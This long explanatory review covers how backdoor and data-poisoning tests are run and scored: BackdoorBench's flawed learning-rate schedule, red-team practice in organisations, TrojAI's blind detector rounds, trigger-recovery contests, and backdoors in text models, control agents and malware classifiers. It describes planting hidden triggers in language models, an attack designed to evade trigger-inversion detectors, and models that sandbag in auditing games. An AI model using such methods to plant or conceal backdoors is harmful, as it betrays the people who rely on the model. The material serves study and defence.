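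On ImageNet-1K, NAD ruined the models' clean accuracy, and PDB did not finish within the ten-hour limit. The only defence that worked was Metasift, which checks the data before training. It kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% and the attack success rate at or below 1%. Yet on CIFAR-100, Metasift left models with an average clean accuracy of about 13% even when the data contained no poison. A company that chose its defence from the CIFAR-100 results would have rejected the only one that worked on ImageNet-1K.

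Abad and colleagues deliberately ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, since a defender facing an unknown attack has no obvious way to tune them. They acknowledge that this probably makes several defences look worse than they are. A developer who tuned NAD for ImageNet-1K might get a better result without contradicting theirs, because the review tested the defences untuned.

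Such reviews are rare because they take so much computing. The 2,798 successful runs in these experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, yet many single results are still uncertain. When the researchers repeated one attack ten times on CIFAR-100, success rates varied widely for more than half of the defences.

### One line in a settings file

Many researchers use BackdoorBench, a public toolkit and leaderboard, to make their results comparable. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that a training setting had distorted part of it.

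Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which tends to improve the finished model. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, including WaNet, the settings schedule the first reduction after 100 passes through the data, but training stops at that point, so the rate never falls. The attacks' inventors had used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without changing the schedule.

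As a result, the poisoned models start out less accurate than they should be. Some defences involve further training, which makes up the lost accuracy. On the leaderboard, these defences appear to remove the backdoor and improve the model at the same time.

To isolate the cause, the researchers swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets, whose models had trained properly. They applied three defences to almost clean versions of the models, trained with at most ten poisoned images because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. These versions had no working backdoor to remove, so any change in accuracy had to come from the defence. The table shows the average loss of accuracy over 11 training runs per row, and a negative value means accuracy rose.

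| Model and schedule | Accuracy before defence | Average cost of the three defences |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied (rate never falls) | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet, corrected | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
| BadNets, as supplied (rate falls) | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets, with the faulty schedule | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

The apparent gain depended on the schedule, not the attack. Of 48 papers that proposed defences and cited BackdoorBench, two used the affected models to support a claim that their method did not reduce accuracy. CGD, one of these methods, had a reported improvement of 3.4% on WaNet. When Xu, Xu and Zhu ran it on the almost clean WaNet model, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the faulty schedule and fell by 0.41 with the corrected one.

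Correcting the schedule hardly changed the leaderboard's order of defences against a given attack, because those defences all start from the same model. For WaNet, 3 of 28 pairs of defences swapped places, and each swap could have been due to chance. The main risk from the error was in reading a cost on its own or comparing costs across attacks.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, found a different problem with the same measure. They applied a repair method called D3 to a backdoored model trained on CIFAR-100. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but in each of three repetitions, one class of images lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 equal classes, so a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25, and small gains elsewhere can easily outweigh it. Two organisations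 could test the same repaired model and disagree about whether it is fit to use, because one looked at the average and the other at the class it cared about.

Tajalli and colleagues give further examples of how much the dataset matters. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, the clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette. Raising the poisoned share from 0.3% to 5% cut the success rate of another attack, Adap-Patch, from 92.2% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 3.0% to 66.7% on CIFAR-100. Three of the researchers also worked on the 183-paper review, so this is not a fully independent check of its findings. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attacks and defences are also highly sensitive to test choices when several organisations train a model together.

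### What organisations mean by a red team

The studies discussed so far at least set out to measure the same things. Exercises inside organisations differ more fundamentally, starting with who takes part. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by number of participants, from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000, and by whether they were professional red teamers, experts in another field, or paid crowdworkers.

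Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to red teaming of generative AI. Most of the interviewees' work concerned harmful output, not poisoning, and the group is too small to show how common any practice is. But the interviews reveal pressures that would also affect a poisoning test.

The interviewees disagreed about what red teaming is. Two who worked for outside contractors described it as playing a hacker to find weaknesses in a system. Others, employed by technology companies, described it as evaluating how a system responds. An outside expert in risk management compared it to content moderation. Some worked from a fixed list. For a test of a government system, the risk management expert received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A team with that assignment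 could report an excellent result without looking at the training data.

In most of the organisations, red teaming began only after the product was built, and sometimes just before release. Starting this late would weaken a poisoning test more than a test of prompts. Poison enters while the company collects its data, and a team that arrives after training can do little except query the finished model, which rarely reveals a backdoor. If the team does find a weakness in how the company gathers data, the company may have to retrain the model, the kind of delay that managers resist.

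Some interviewees had met that resistance. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In another, the team interrupted the sensors of a weather-prediction system and generated false disaster reports, and its leaders eventually ordered it to stop. An organisation that halts an exercise when the red team starts to succeed will record fewer successes than one that lets the exercise finish, even if their systems are equally weak.

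Staffing varied as well. On one project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the fixes. One interviewee thought working closely with the developers made red teamers less creative, because they attacked the parts of the system they already knew. An outside team would avoid this habit but might have less access to the data and training code, so inside and outside teams could find different weaknesses in the same pipeline.

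### AI teams and cybersecurity teams

A red team's professional background also influences what it tests. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares AI red teaming with the older practice in cybersecurity, using an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team that exploited an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the stages that come before an attack in cybersecurity, such as agreeing terms with the owner and scanning the system for ways in.

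With this division, a cybersecurity team running a poisoning exercise could find out whether an attacker can take over a contractor's account, but might not know how to make poison that works. An AI team might be able to make the poison but not test the account's security. One team might report that the account can be taken over and the other that its poison works 95% of the time, but neither report would estimate the chance that a real attacker could do both.

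Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity, because real attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, whether it lies in the model or the software around it. The paper also presents the opposing view, that AI is different enough to need its own institutions, and that applying cybersecurity's practices might impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly.

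One of those habits is to write rules of engagement before the test. These set the scope, the threat model, the limits on what the team may do, its legal protection and what it will report. For poisoning, the rules would have to specify whether the team may submit poisoned data through a live supplier channel or only to a copy, and whether the people who check the data know about the test. In the invented recycling exercise, the reviewer did not know and approved the batch. A warned reviewer might have stopped it, and the same pipeline would then have passed the test.

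Disclosure practices also differ. In cybersecurity, the finder of a flaw usually tells the affected companies first and publishes later, under an agreed procedure. The researchers who showed that attackers could buy lapsed domains did much the same by contacting the datasets' maintainers. Sinha and colleagues say that AI researchers often skip this step, and that the usage policies of leading AI companies often fail to protect people who test in good faith. They cite a weakness that let people extract training data from language models. OpenAI fixed it after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

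Poisoning methods are harder to disclose than ordinary software bugs. Developers can often fix a bug with a small change to the code, whereas many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. A company that finds a working poisoning method may therefore have good reason to wait before publishing it, and until it publishes, other companies cannot repeat the test.

### Three reasons why results differ

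When two results disagree, the teams may have asked different questions. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* planted backdoors that worked between 96.7% and 100% of the time, using two easy image sets and at least 5% poison. Those conditions are reasonable for its purpose, which was to give students and practitioners a simple baseline. The single-digit rates in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark do not imply that either study is wrong. A clear statement of what each team wanted to know would resolve the disagreement without another experiment.

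Teams may also have asked the same question under different conditions. They can then find the cause of the disagreement by changing one condition at a time, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did, although this misses cases where two conditions matter only in combination. Testing every combination of seven conditions with two options each would take 128 experiments, or 12,800 training runs at 100 trials per experiment. Xu, Xu and Zhu needed only four combinations because they already suspected the schedule. They swapped it in both directions, which gave stronger evidence than correcting WaNet alone would have.

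Finally, testers may not publish their conditions, so nobody can tell which of the other two explanations applies. Abad and colleagues found that about 20% of the papers they reviewed came without source code. Even when the conditions are published, readers may not notice a problem. BackdoorBench's settings were public, and its 2022 paper listed the unusual schedule for two of the three attacks, but none of the 48 defence papers that Xu, Xu and Zhu read mentioned that the models were undertrained.

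Companies have less incentive to publish than academic researchers. Ren and colleagues note that an organisation risks its reputation when it discloses what a red team found. One of their interviewees, an engineer in online retail, said the company aimed only to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would focus on the worst.

AI laboratories have published detailed research on poisoning, including the 250-document study, which Anthropic contributed to, and Microsoft's paper on its scanner. But neither paper measures whether the checks on a company's own training data would stop an attacker.

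A reader looking for a test of the pipeline would have to check the company's system cards and risk reports, where laboratories describe how they tested a model. A statement that a red team "tested for poisoning" would not be enough, because the team might have altered training data, scanned the finished model or only questioned it, and these exercises support very different conclusions. If the documents mention no test, one may still have taken place, because a company may withhold the details of its filters to avoid helping attackers.

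### When a red team can do without comparable numbers

A red team could reply that none of this is its concern. Its job is to find vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability is worth fixing whatever the attack's success rate would be on another dataset. The recycling firm, for example, did not need a benchmark to learn that its reviewer approved stickered bottles labelled "cardboard".

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, offer some support for this reply, though they do not discuss comparability directly. They trace red teaming back to Prussian war games and describe it as an exercise in critical thinking, centred on what people did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real conditions. For training data, this means examining the data's quality and how the organisation collects it, stores it and controls access to it. Much of this work produces no success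 rate. Majumdar and colleagues recommend pairing red teaming with systematic testing, which could provide the comparable numbers.

Adapting an exercise to one organisation can also make it more useful. Sinha and colleagues want red teams to imitate the attackers that a particular system is likely to face. A hospital and a recycling firm have different suppliers and attackers. If both had to use 25 poisoned images and a 5-by-5 patch, their results would be easier to compare but less informative about their own risks.

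The reply is most convincing when the red team succeeds. If the team finds nothing, the organisation will want to know how hard the team tried. To answer, the team would have to report the poison budget, the attacks, the number of training runs and the other conditions that make tests comparable. A company also needs comparable figures to choose between two data suppliers or show that its defences have improved since last year.

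Even a team that only looks for weaknesses has to check whether a fix worked. Suppose the recycling firm trains its reviewers to recognise suspicious stickers, and the attack's success rate falls from 95% to 20% in a second exercise. If the red team used a smaller sticker the second time, the firm cannot tell whether the training or the sticker caused the drop.

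## Blind tests of the defenders

In a blind test, the organisers prepare the poisoned models in advance, so every defender faces the same attacks, and they keep the answers secret. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, ran a series of these tests from 2020 to 2024.

The programme focused mainly on how to check a finished model that somebody else had trained. The planners reasoned that organisations often get their models from suppliers or public repositories and cannot see the training data. The programme largely left out methods that search the data itself for poison.

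### How TrojAI ran its tests

Each round covered one task, such as classifying road signs or answering questions. The evaluators trained some models on clean data, planted backdoors in others and usually divided them into three sets. They published the training set with labels showing which models had backdoors, so that competitors could develop detectors on it. They used a hidden test set for the official scores, and another hidden set, the holdout, to check whether a detector that did well on the test set would do as well on new models.

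Reese and colleagues put the total at 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Only 194 models, or 1%, were in the rounds on large language models.

Competitors never received the hidden models. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and uploaded it. NIST ran the container on its own computers with the network disconnected and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Withholding the models kept teams from studying them by hand, since the programme's goal was to develop tools that work automatically. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a skilled investigator could find in a few weeks with one model.

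The sealed design still leaked a little information, because teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and use the scores to gradually tune it to models they had never seen. The holdout set was meant to reveal this tuning.

### Scoring the detectors

A detector estimates the probability that each model is poisoned. TrojAI at first scored them by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A lower score is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Because confident mistakes raise the score sharply, teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. In one image round of 2020, a detector scored 6.19, far worse than 0.69, although it was clearly better than chance at telling poisoned models from clean ones.

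The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models. To use a detector, somebody has to choose a threshold above which a model counts as poisoned. A lower threshold catches more poisoned models but also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the share of poisoned models caught against the share of clean models flagged, for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one:

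AUC = (1/*n₁n₀*) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[*sᵢ* > *sⱼ*],

where *sᵢ* are the scores of the *n₁* poisoned models, *sⱼ* are those of the *n₀* clean models, and a tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three poisoned models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs, only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

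AUC is a coarse measure when there are few test models. A language-model round in April 2024 had 12. If half were poisoned, there were 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of one clean and one poisoned model, and putting a single pair in the wrong order would lower the AUC from 1 to 0.972. Four teams reached 1.00 in this round, so the test could not rank them. A perfect score is very unlikely to be luck, because a detector that guessed at random would get one in 924 attempts on average. But it doesn't prove that the detector is nearly perfect. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would get a perfect score on about two in five such test sets.

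### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most of the successful detectors used one of two approaches. In weight analysis, the detector examines a model's parameters without running it. It computes summary statistics for each layer, such as the average and the extreme values, and passes them to a classifier trained on models already known to be poisoned or clean. This is fast and worked well on small networks. One team's version scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors and two on game-playing agents, and took about ten minutes to check all the models in the first malware round. In a round on object detection, where models find and label objects in photographs, it ran for 34 hours and scored 0.75.

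The same team tested the effect of model size, keeping the dataset and type of trigger fixed, and found that detection became less accurate as the models grew. In a larger network, a backdoor can spread across more parameters, so each one needs to change less. But a larger network also produces more summary figures, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and a shortage of them may explain some of the decline.

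How the evaluators train the models also affects detectors' scores. If every model in a round is fine-tuned from one public model, a detector can subtract the original parameters and inspect what changed. Networks trained from scratch have no common original, and two of them can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. On small digit classifiers trained from scratch, a simple weight-based detector scored 0.54, little better than guessing. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised this to 0.87. On ResNet road-sign classifiers that started from pretrained models, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80. TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could, partly to make the problem harder, but could not afford to do so for large language models.

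In trigger inversion, the detector takes some ordinary inputs and searches for a small change that would move all of them into one class. If a very small change is enough, the model is suspect. This approach can produce a candidate trigger for people to examine, while weight analysis gives only a probability.

The drawback is that the search is slow, since the attacker could have chosen any class and any trigger. In one object-detection round, existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, but the rules allowed ten minutes. A method called ODSCAN, which drops unpromising candidates during the search, finished in a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN scored 0.93 in the round where weight analysis scored 0.75. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

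For language models, the number of possible triggers is too large to search in this way, so the detector BAIT looks for the planted response instead. If a model has learned to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence, it is very likely to complete that sentence when given the opening, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible opening and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the text that follows. BAIT and a method that looks for memorised text both scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round.

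These perfect scores are partly due to how the evaluators built the backdoors. The models had memorised the triggers as well as the responses, so a model given the word "mercury" might complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" by itself. The evaluators found these backdoors too easy to detect and later planted ones that change the content of an answer without specifying its exact wording. Their final report still describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

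### Detectors fitted to one round

The evaluators ran the entries from three successive image rounds on the models from all three rounds to find out whether the detectors had learned general signs of poisoning. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's entries did well on the December 2020 models but failed on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's entries became more general with each round, and by the third they also did well on the first round's models.

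The evaluators also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 round. Three early entries from one team did very well on the published training models and poorly on both hidden sets, so they had largely memorised the examples. Overall, the evaluators found that scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set. This suggests that the limit on submissions kept teams from tuning their detectors to the leaderboard, at least in this round.

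A broader analysis found that many detectors still worked when the type of network or the source of the data changed, but were very sensitive to other settings, including the learning rate, the length of training and the properties of the trigger. A supplier chooses most of these settings without consulting the buyer, so a detector's score in one round is a poor predictor of how well it would work on that supplier's models.

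Combining detectors helped. For the December 2020 round, the evaluators fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into another classifier. Its cross-entropy on holdout models was 0.148, about 0.08 lower than that of the best combination from a single team. A combination of five detectors, chosen from all three teams, did almost as well as the full 17. The evaluators concluded that several competing teams had been crucial to the programme.

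### What the admission rules left out

The evaluators used a model in a round only if it met certain standards. In the April 2024 round, a poisoned model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and every backdoor in it had to work more than 95% of the time. Such rules made sense because a backdoor that rarely works is hard to tell from an ordinary fault, and nobody would buy a model that performs badly. Over the whole programme, 28,235 models missed the accuracy standards or were surplus, and the evaluators used some of them to test whether the rules had made detection easier.

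| | Question answering, August 2023 | Language models, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor strength required for admission | Above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Above 95% success for every trigger |
| Weaker backdoors tested later | Mostly 0.1 to 0.4, none above 0.6 | 95% or less for every trigger, in 12 models |
| Detectors tested | All entries up to March 2024 | Best entry from each team |
| Change in ROC-AUC | Median loss below 0.05 | From 1.00 to near guessing in the worst case |

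In the question-answering round, the detectors' scores fell only slightly even though the backdoors were far weaker. In the language-model round, the four teams with perfect scores had widely varying results on the weak backdoors, and the worst was close to random guessing. The exact size of each drop is uncertain because there were so few models, but a few misordered pairs can't explain a fall from 1.00 to about 0.5. A backdoor counted as "weak" if it missed the 95% standard, so some of these backdoors might still have been useful to an attacker.

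An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly may not need a reliable backdoor. With a 20% success rate, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success. A weaker backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples, which makes it easier to plant. A test that includes only strong backdoors leaves out an attack that some attackers would have good reason to prefer.

Less obvious choices, such as where the attacker's response appears in the training text, can also affect detection. The evaluators trained simple probes to detect an active backdoor from a language model's internal activity. The probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 when the response had always come straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The probes had learned from examples containing the real trigger, which a defender would not have, so these figures show only how much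 the way a backdoor is built affects how easily it can be detected.

### False alarms and natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model may consistently confuse two classes, which looks much like the effect of a backdoor. Even when nobody has planted a backdoor, a carefully computed pattern can often fool a well-trained image classifier. To reduce false alarms, the evaluators required high accuracy and trained many models to resist such patterns.

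In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean test models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models tended to have had more of the training meant to make them resistant, so that training may have caused some of the false alarms. In one round on product-review sentiment, half of these models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections the evaluators used. The evaluators could not tell whether such data creates weaknesses or was unfamiliar to the detectors.

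Some clean models have weaknesses that work like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and so associates grass with cows. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it without poisoning anything. A detector that flags such a model as poisoned has produced a false positive, but the warning may still be useful to the owner.

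The evaluators tested how strong natural trojans can be by computing patches designed to make the road-sign models from the September 2022 round misread signs. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, the rest were about equally effective on clean and poisoned models. None of the remaining small patches on the signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural trojans were a different class of problem and had not distorted the competition's scores.

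That conclusion depends partly on the admission rules. If backdoors that work 40% of the time also count, the success rates of planted and natural weaknesses overlap and no longer distinguish the two. The September 2022 round was also poorly suited to testing for a link with false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean test models was wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in the competition, where about half of the models were poisoned. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a set that is half poisoned, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 models in 10,000 are poisoned, the detector catches nine and flags 999 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, even though its AUC is the same.

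An owner who believes an alarm has to discard the model or try to repair it, and repair usually costs some accuracy even if the model was clean. TrojAI's last rounds scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and keeps 95% of the model's accuracy gets a score of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. In the language-model repair round, which measured accuracy with MMLU scores, the leading entry in December 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52. Its repaired models still responded to their triggers 66% of the time on average.

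### Competitions that ask for the trigger

TrojAI's detectors only had to detect whether a model was poisoned. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a public competition, entrants knew that the language models contained backdoors and received the attacker's target strings. They had to find the trigger phrases.

The organisers scored how closely the proposed phrases matched the planted triggers (recall) and how often the phrases produced the target string. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in one entrant's best run, the phrases produced the target 98.7% of the time, but recall was 0.167. Random sentences scored about 0.14 on recall because the scoring gave credit for accidental overlaps in wording, so the entrant had found almost none of the attacker's actual triggers.

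*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same gap across the methods it compared, and questions whether anyone can recover a trigger from the target string alone. It also suggests that the organisers may have made the task easier than it could have been. A different phrase with the same effect is of little use to an owner who wants to block the attacker's phrase. Finding such a phrase doesn't prove poisoning either, since a search may also find phrases that make a clean model produce the string.

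A 2024 competition on image classifiers tested whether people could understand what a detector had found. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one network, told the entrants about 12 of them and kept four secret. They then showed the recovered triggers to 100 people, who chose from eight descriptions, so random choice would have been right 12.5% of the time. An entry from members of the TrojAI evaluation team came second on average. Its method had been designed mainly for patches. With its images, 92% of people recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a trigger that gave the whole picture the texture of elephant skin.

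Auditing games use a similar format to test for hidden behaviour that may have no trigger. One team prepares a model with a concealed property, and another investigates it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models that deliberately perform below their ability, and cites a game about hidden objectives that Marks and colleagues published the same year. A detector that searches for triggers could miss sandbagging or a hidden objective, so a good score in TrojAI would be weak evidence that the detector would work in an auditing game.

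### Attackers the evaluators did not imagine

The evaluators of a blind test know the answers because they planted the backdoors themselves. The test therefore covers only attacks that they thought of and had the resources to build. They could also try only a small fraction of the possible models. In the February 2021 image round, the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, and their analysis of the detectors used about 300.

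They also deliberately excluded backdoors built into a network's structure, because a buyer could find those by comparing the design with published ones. They chose words and phrases as text triggers and left out triggers based on the style of a whole passage. The programme ended without covering speech, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

A sealed test can still contain material the competitors did not expect, and some detectors performed well on it. BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised set of language models on its first attempt, without adjustment. A detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a second that it had not been tuned for. These results are better evidence than high scores on familiar models, but the same evaluators designed both the old and new material.

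A real attacker may also study the detectors. One of TrojAI's own teams did this and found that trigger inversion's search depends on how quickly a model's output changes around inputs that contain the trigger. The team then designed an attack, GRASP, that alters this rate of change. The resulting backdoors evaded gradient-based inversion while remaining effective. Scores from the earlier rounds could not have predicted this, because none of the models tested had been built to defeat inversion.

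Organisers could include such attackers by inviting teams to submit poisoned models as well as detectors, and letting them study their rivals' detectors first. The evaluators would still need to check that each backdoor works and that the model is otherwise usable. They would also have to publish the standards they used for this, because an attacker who needs only one success in ten attempts would count a less reliable backdoor as working.

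## Moving a test from images to text, control tasks and malware

The recycling firm's red team could paste a yellow sticker into any photograph, and the result was still a photograph. Other kinds of data are harder to alter, even for an attacker who can change what the model learns from. A program with a few changed bytes may no longer run, and a robot that learns by trial and error has no fixed set of examples to edit. TrojAI's evaluators met these problems one after another as they moved from images to text, navigation and malware detection.

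### Images

TrojAI's first models classified traffic signs. The evaluators pasted a sign onto a street photograph, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the label. Reese and colleagues describe later triggers that worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model to respond to the trigger only on a certain class, the evaluators also put the polygon on other signs and left those labels correct. A model could have up to four triggers.

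A selective trigger needs different scoring. Suppose the recycling firm's sticker worked only on glass. If the team tested it on all 9,000 photographs that don't show cardboard, even a perfect backdoor would succeed only about 11% of the time, because 1,000 of those photographs show glass.

Other triggers had no position because they changed the colour of the whole picture, as a sepia filter does. The evaluators called these "Instagram triggers". Many detectors look for a small patch that changes the model's answer, so they are poorly suited to finding a change to every pixel. UNICORN, a method from one of TrojAI's teams, is meant to solve this by learning a transformation of the image along with the trigger. In tests with eight kinds of backdoor, the triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average.

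A colour filter is a plausible trigger for a model that receives uploaded photographs, because people often apply filters before uploading. It is less plausible against a live camera, because the attacker would have to change the appearance of the whole scene rather than stick a patch on an object.

### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. A trigger can make the detector delete a box, add one where there is nothing, move one or mislabel one. In one of TrojAI's examples, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that animal but still find the others. Other triggers affected every object of a class. In a real street scene, the evaluators put a trigger on a roundabout, where it might be mistaken for public art.

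The tester therefore needs a separate definition of success for each effect. For deletion, the measure could be the share of triggered objects that the model misses, compared with the share a clean model misses. For a moved box, the tester has to decide how far the box must move to count. In the zebra example, the tester also has to check that the model still finds the zebras when there is no patch, because otherwise the poison may just have made it bad at finding zebras.

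Scanners designed for image classifiers were far too slow for object detectors, because they had to search for the object and box the trigger affected as well as the false class. They also had difficulty distinguishing planted triggers from patches that happen to fool a clean model. Such patches can work more than half the time, while a scanner's reconstruction of a real trigger often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN, a faster scanner, therefore also uses the model's confidence in each box. Its accuracy averaged 94% on 594 models, compared with 61% for six adapted image scanners and 51% for labelling every model clean.

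### Text

TrojAI's text triggers were words or short phrases inserted into the input. Random combinations of words rarely occur by accident, but a reader is likely to notice them. Common idioms are less noticeable, but ordinary users could type them and set off the backdoor unintentionally.

In the early text rounds, some models only had to choose a label, such as whether a review was positive, so the scoring used for images still worked. Large language models caused a new problem because they often completed a memorised trigger when given its first word. Image classifiers don't have this weakness because they learn to predict only the label, not the trigger.

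The evaluators kept fixed phrases as triggers when they switched to responses that changed an answer's meaning. They used an open Llama model to help write poisoned answers to ordinary questions. In one version, the poisoned model answered correctly and then moved on to an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. It also made up advertisements that were not in its training data. A tester can't find these by searching for a fixed string, so somebody has to judge the answers.

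The trigger can also depend on meaning. Reese and colleagues cite a method by Grimes and colleagues that makes a backdoor respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the question. But Grimes and colleagues edited the model's parameters directly, so their attacker had more access than someone who can only alter training data.

### Control tasks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. Because the agent produces its own training data as it acts, there is no fixed dataset to poison. The tester instead alters the training environment, adding a trigger to some of the agent's observations and changing the reward when the trigger is present. Reese and colleagues consider the reward the more important change because it determines what the agent learns to do.

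An early attack on agents that played Atari games stayed close to the image protocol, using a grey square in the corner of the screen as the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators chose a simpler setting, a grid called LavaWorld. The agent starts in the top left corner, sees only a block of seven by seven squares in front of it, and has to reach a green square in the bottom right. A line of lava with one safe gap crosses the grid, and stepping into the lava kills the agent. If the agent reaches the green square at step *t* of the *T* steps allowed, its reward is

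*R* = 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*,

so a faster route earns more. Arriving after 20 of 100 steps, for example, earns 0.82.

The trigger changes the numbers that encode the agent's view, multiplying each by one constant and adding another. When it is present, the agent earns a reward for entering the lava and nothing for reaching the green square. The evaluators mixed ordinary and poisoned experience until the agent crossed safely without the trigger and walked into the lava with it. The best mix depended on the environment, the trigger and the training method, so the amount of poison used in one control task is a poor guide to the amount needed in another. A tester also has to compare runs with and without the trigger, because a badly trained agent may walk into lava anyway.

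This trigger isn't very realistic, because the attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the agent's sensors and its neural network. So the evaluators built a second grid with randomly placed lava, where the trigger was a cross of five lava squares. The cross could occur naturally, and an attacker could create it by arranging the surroundings. In another environment, a simulated car learned to chase an obstacle it was supposed to avoid whenever other moving objects flanked or tailed it.

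In a third environment, the agent had to remember an object it had seen in a room and find the matching one at the end of a corridor. The trigger was a pattern of colours on the walls, which was out of sight by the time the agent chose the wrong object. An investigator who looked only at what the agent saw at that moment would find nothing unusual.

Natural triggers can appear by accident, as idioms can in text. They are also rare in training, so the evaluators generated some grids that always contained the cross. An attacker would need control of the training environment to add such grids or change the reward, which is more access than the recycling firm's contractor had. An attacker who can only supply data may have a better chance when an agent learns by imitating recorded behaviour. The evaluators found that hidden behaviour was easy to plant this way too.

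### Malware and network traffic

Security firms often train malware classifiers on files that anyone can submit, but antivirus programs assign the labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies a clean-label attack on such classifiers. The attacker puts a trigger in harmless programs, which keep their correct label, and later puts the same trigger in malware. The attack succeeds when the poisoned classifier misses malware that a clean one would catch.

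The researchers tested classifiers that used 2,351 numerical features of each Windows program, and the trigger was a set of values for a few of these features. An attacker who could change any feature needed to change only eight. With 6,000 poisoned programs, or 1% of the training set, one classifier caught fewer than 3% of the malware samples that carried the trigger.

However, these experiments changed lists of numbers, not working programs. Most of the features are hashes, which an attacker can't easily set to a chosen value, and leaving them out reduced the number of features to 35. Some of those depend on each other, since adding a writable section to a file, for example, also increases its total number of sections. That left 17 features the researchers could safely edit. With edits limited to these features and the same 1% of poison, the classifier caught 56% of the triggered malware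 in one set of tests. The attacker needed about twice as much poison to make the attack as strong as before.

The researchers then built altered files and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. They couldn't insert the trigger into some files, mostly because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. Every harmless program with the trigger kept its label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware remained malicious. Overall, they estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malware.

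Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time in a test that only changes feature values. If 47% of the malware can carry the trigger and still work, and the attack is equally effective on those files, it would succeed on only about 42% of the whole collection. An attacker who can choose which malware to use, or write their own, would see a smaller drop in success. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn that triggers designed as feature values may lose their effect in a working program.

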